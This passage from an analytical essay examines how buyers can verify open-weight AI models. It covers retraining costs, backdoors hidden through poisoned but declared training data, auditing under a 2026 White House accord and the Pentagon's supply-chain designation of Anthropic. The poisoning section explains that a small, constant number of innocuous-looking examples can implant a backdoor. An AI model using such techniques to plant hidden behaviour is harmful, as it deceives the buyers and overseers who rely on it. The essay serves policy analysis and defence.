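This is expensive but possible for a large organisation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 9 billion weights and an assumed 5 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10²³ operations. A thousand processors, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about eight days. At $2 an hour per processor, this would cost roughly $375,000, not counting failed attempts. A buyer with that much money and expertise might prefer to choose its own data as well.

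The new copy contains nothing that the maker added secretly during training, which is better assurance than any of the records or proofs provide. But the copy is hard to use as evidence that the maker lied. Small rounding differences between machines accumulate over training, so the published model's weights can differ from the copy's even if the maker trained it honestly.

### Poison in the declared data

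None of these methods stops a maker from hiding a backdoor in the data it declares. If the published dataset includes the poisoned examples, the signed log is still accurate, the proof of training is still valid, and a buyer who retrains the model on that data reproduces the backdoor. A chip designer has the same problem with a bought-in block that already contains a trojan.

Nobody can read five trillion tokens, which is nearly 4 trillion words and would take one person more than 28,000 years at 250 words a minute. Software can search the text, but only for things an analyst has thought of. In a 2025 experiment cited by Liu and Sharma, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples regardless of the dataset's size, so the poison in a larger dataset is a smaller share of the text but no less effective. The examples don't have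 to look malicious either, since a security flaw in a program could be an ordinary programmer's mistake.

A maker who plants a backdoor takes a risk by declaring the training data, because the declaration leaves a permanent record. Once someone discovers the trigger, investigators can find the examples that taught it, count them and try to trace who added them. The people who found the hidden test port in the ProASIC3 chip had no such record and could not determine what its designer intended. A maker who expects the backdoor to stay secret for years may accept the risk, but one who could lose customers might not.

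### Auditors under the White House accord

Another option is to vet the organisation, as the Pentagon vets foundries. Six US companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a board committee receives the reports.

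The dates came later and appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report on a 3 December meeting between officials and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

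*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the accord has no clear penalties and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the companies are supposed to monitor.

The auditors will see the controls and whatever evidence the company provides about how those controls work. They could find out, for example, whether a company runs the tests it describes and fixes the problems it finds. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems. The four layers don't include a search for planted backdoors, and they don't state that the auditor may inspect training data or weights.

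An audit of this kind could still make it harder for one employee to poison a model, if the controls limit who can change the data. It offers little protection against the company itself, and accreditation left a similar gap at foundries. The company hires the auditor, and a company that planted a backdoor would not list it among the risks to monitor.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and still meet the commitment. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and outside review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells such assessments, so it would benefit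 from stricter rules, but the gaps she describes are real.

Desai models AI auditing on financial auditing and cybersecurity assessment, where professional bodies have spent decades setting standards. These precedents fit the problem less well than she suggests. An accountant can compare a company's books with bank statements that the company doesn't control, and a foundry auditor at least has the customer's layout to check against, but an AI auditor has no comparable outside record of what went into a training run.

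The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) also proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers, in its case over the deployment of American AI abroad. It discloses the firm's own interest in the idea, and leaves open who would accredit the overseers, who would be liable for their mistakes, and how to avoid depending on a few firms the way the Pentagon depended on IBM.

The accord's supporters see an advantage in leaving the details to industry. In the libertarian Cato Institute's commentary *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls this path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but also finds questions that the accord doesn't answer. Companies can agree on voluntary standards faster than Congress can pass a law, and the accord allows for turning those standards into law later.

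For someone choosing an open-weight model, the larger limitation is that all six signatories are American. A US buyer is more likely to distrust a maker like Alibaba, the Chinese company that publishes the Qwen models, than one that has agreed to an audit.

### An AI company as a supply chain risk

The US government can also refuse to buy from a maker. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might sabotage a system or maliciously add an unwanted function to it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to agencies across the government and covers sabotage by "any person". Both laws define supply chain risk in terms that describe a hardware trojan well.

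In early 2026 the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to failed negotiations over a $200 million contract from July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The supply chain risk designation restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

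Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in a federal court in San Francisco and won in August 2026. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic lost there two to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk covered by the law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's phrase "ample support".

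Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The wording may have helped the Pentagon in the Washington case, since an American company is easier to describe as "any person" than as an adversary.

A practical argument for the appeals ruling is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). A commander can't easily plan around a tool that might refuse a task, and a supplier that controls a model's updates can change which tasks the model refuses.

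Critics answer that this is a disagreement over contract terms, and that the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without declaring Anthropic a security risk and restricting defense contractors too. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain.

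The critics are right that this is very different from sabotaged components. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, whereas a trojan or a model backdoor is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it. If open restrictions can lead to exclusion, suppliers have a reason to say less about their models' limits.

The designation protects the Pentagon from depending on a company whose terms it rejects, but it gives other buyers no evidence about what is in Claude's weights. After the appeals ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord.
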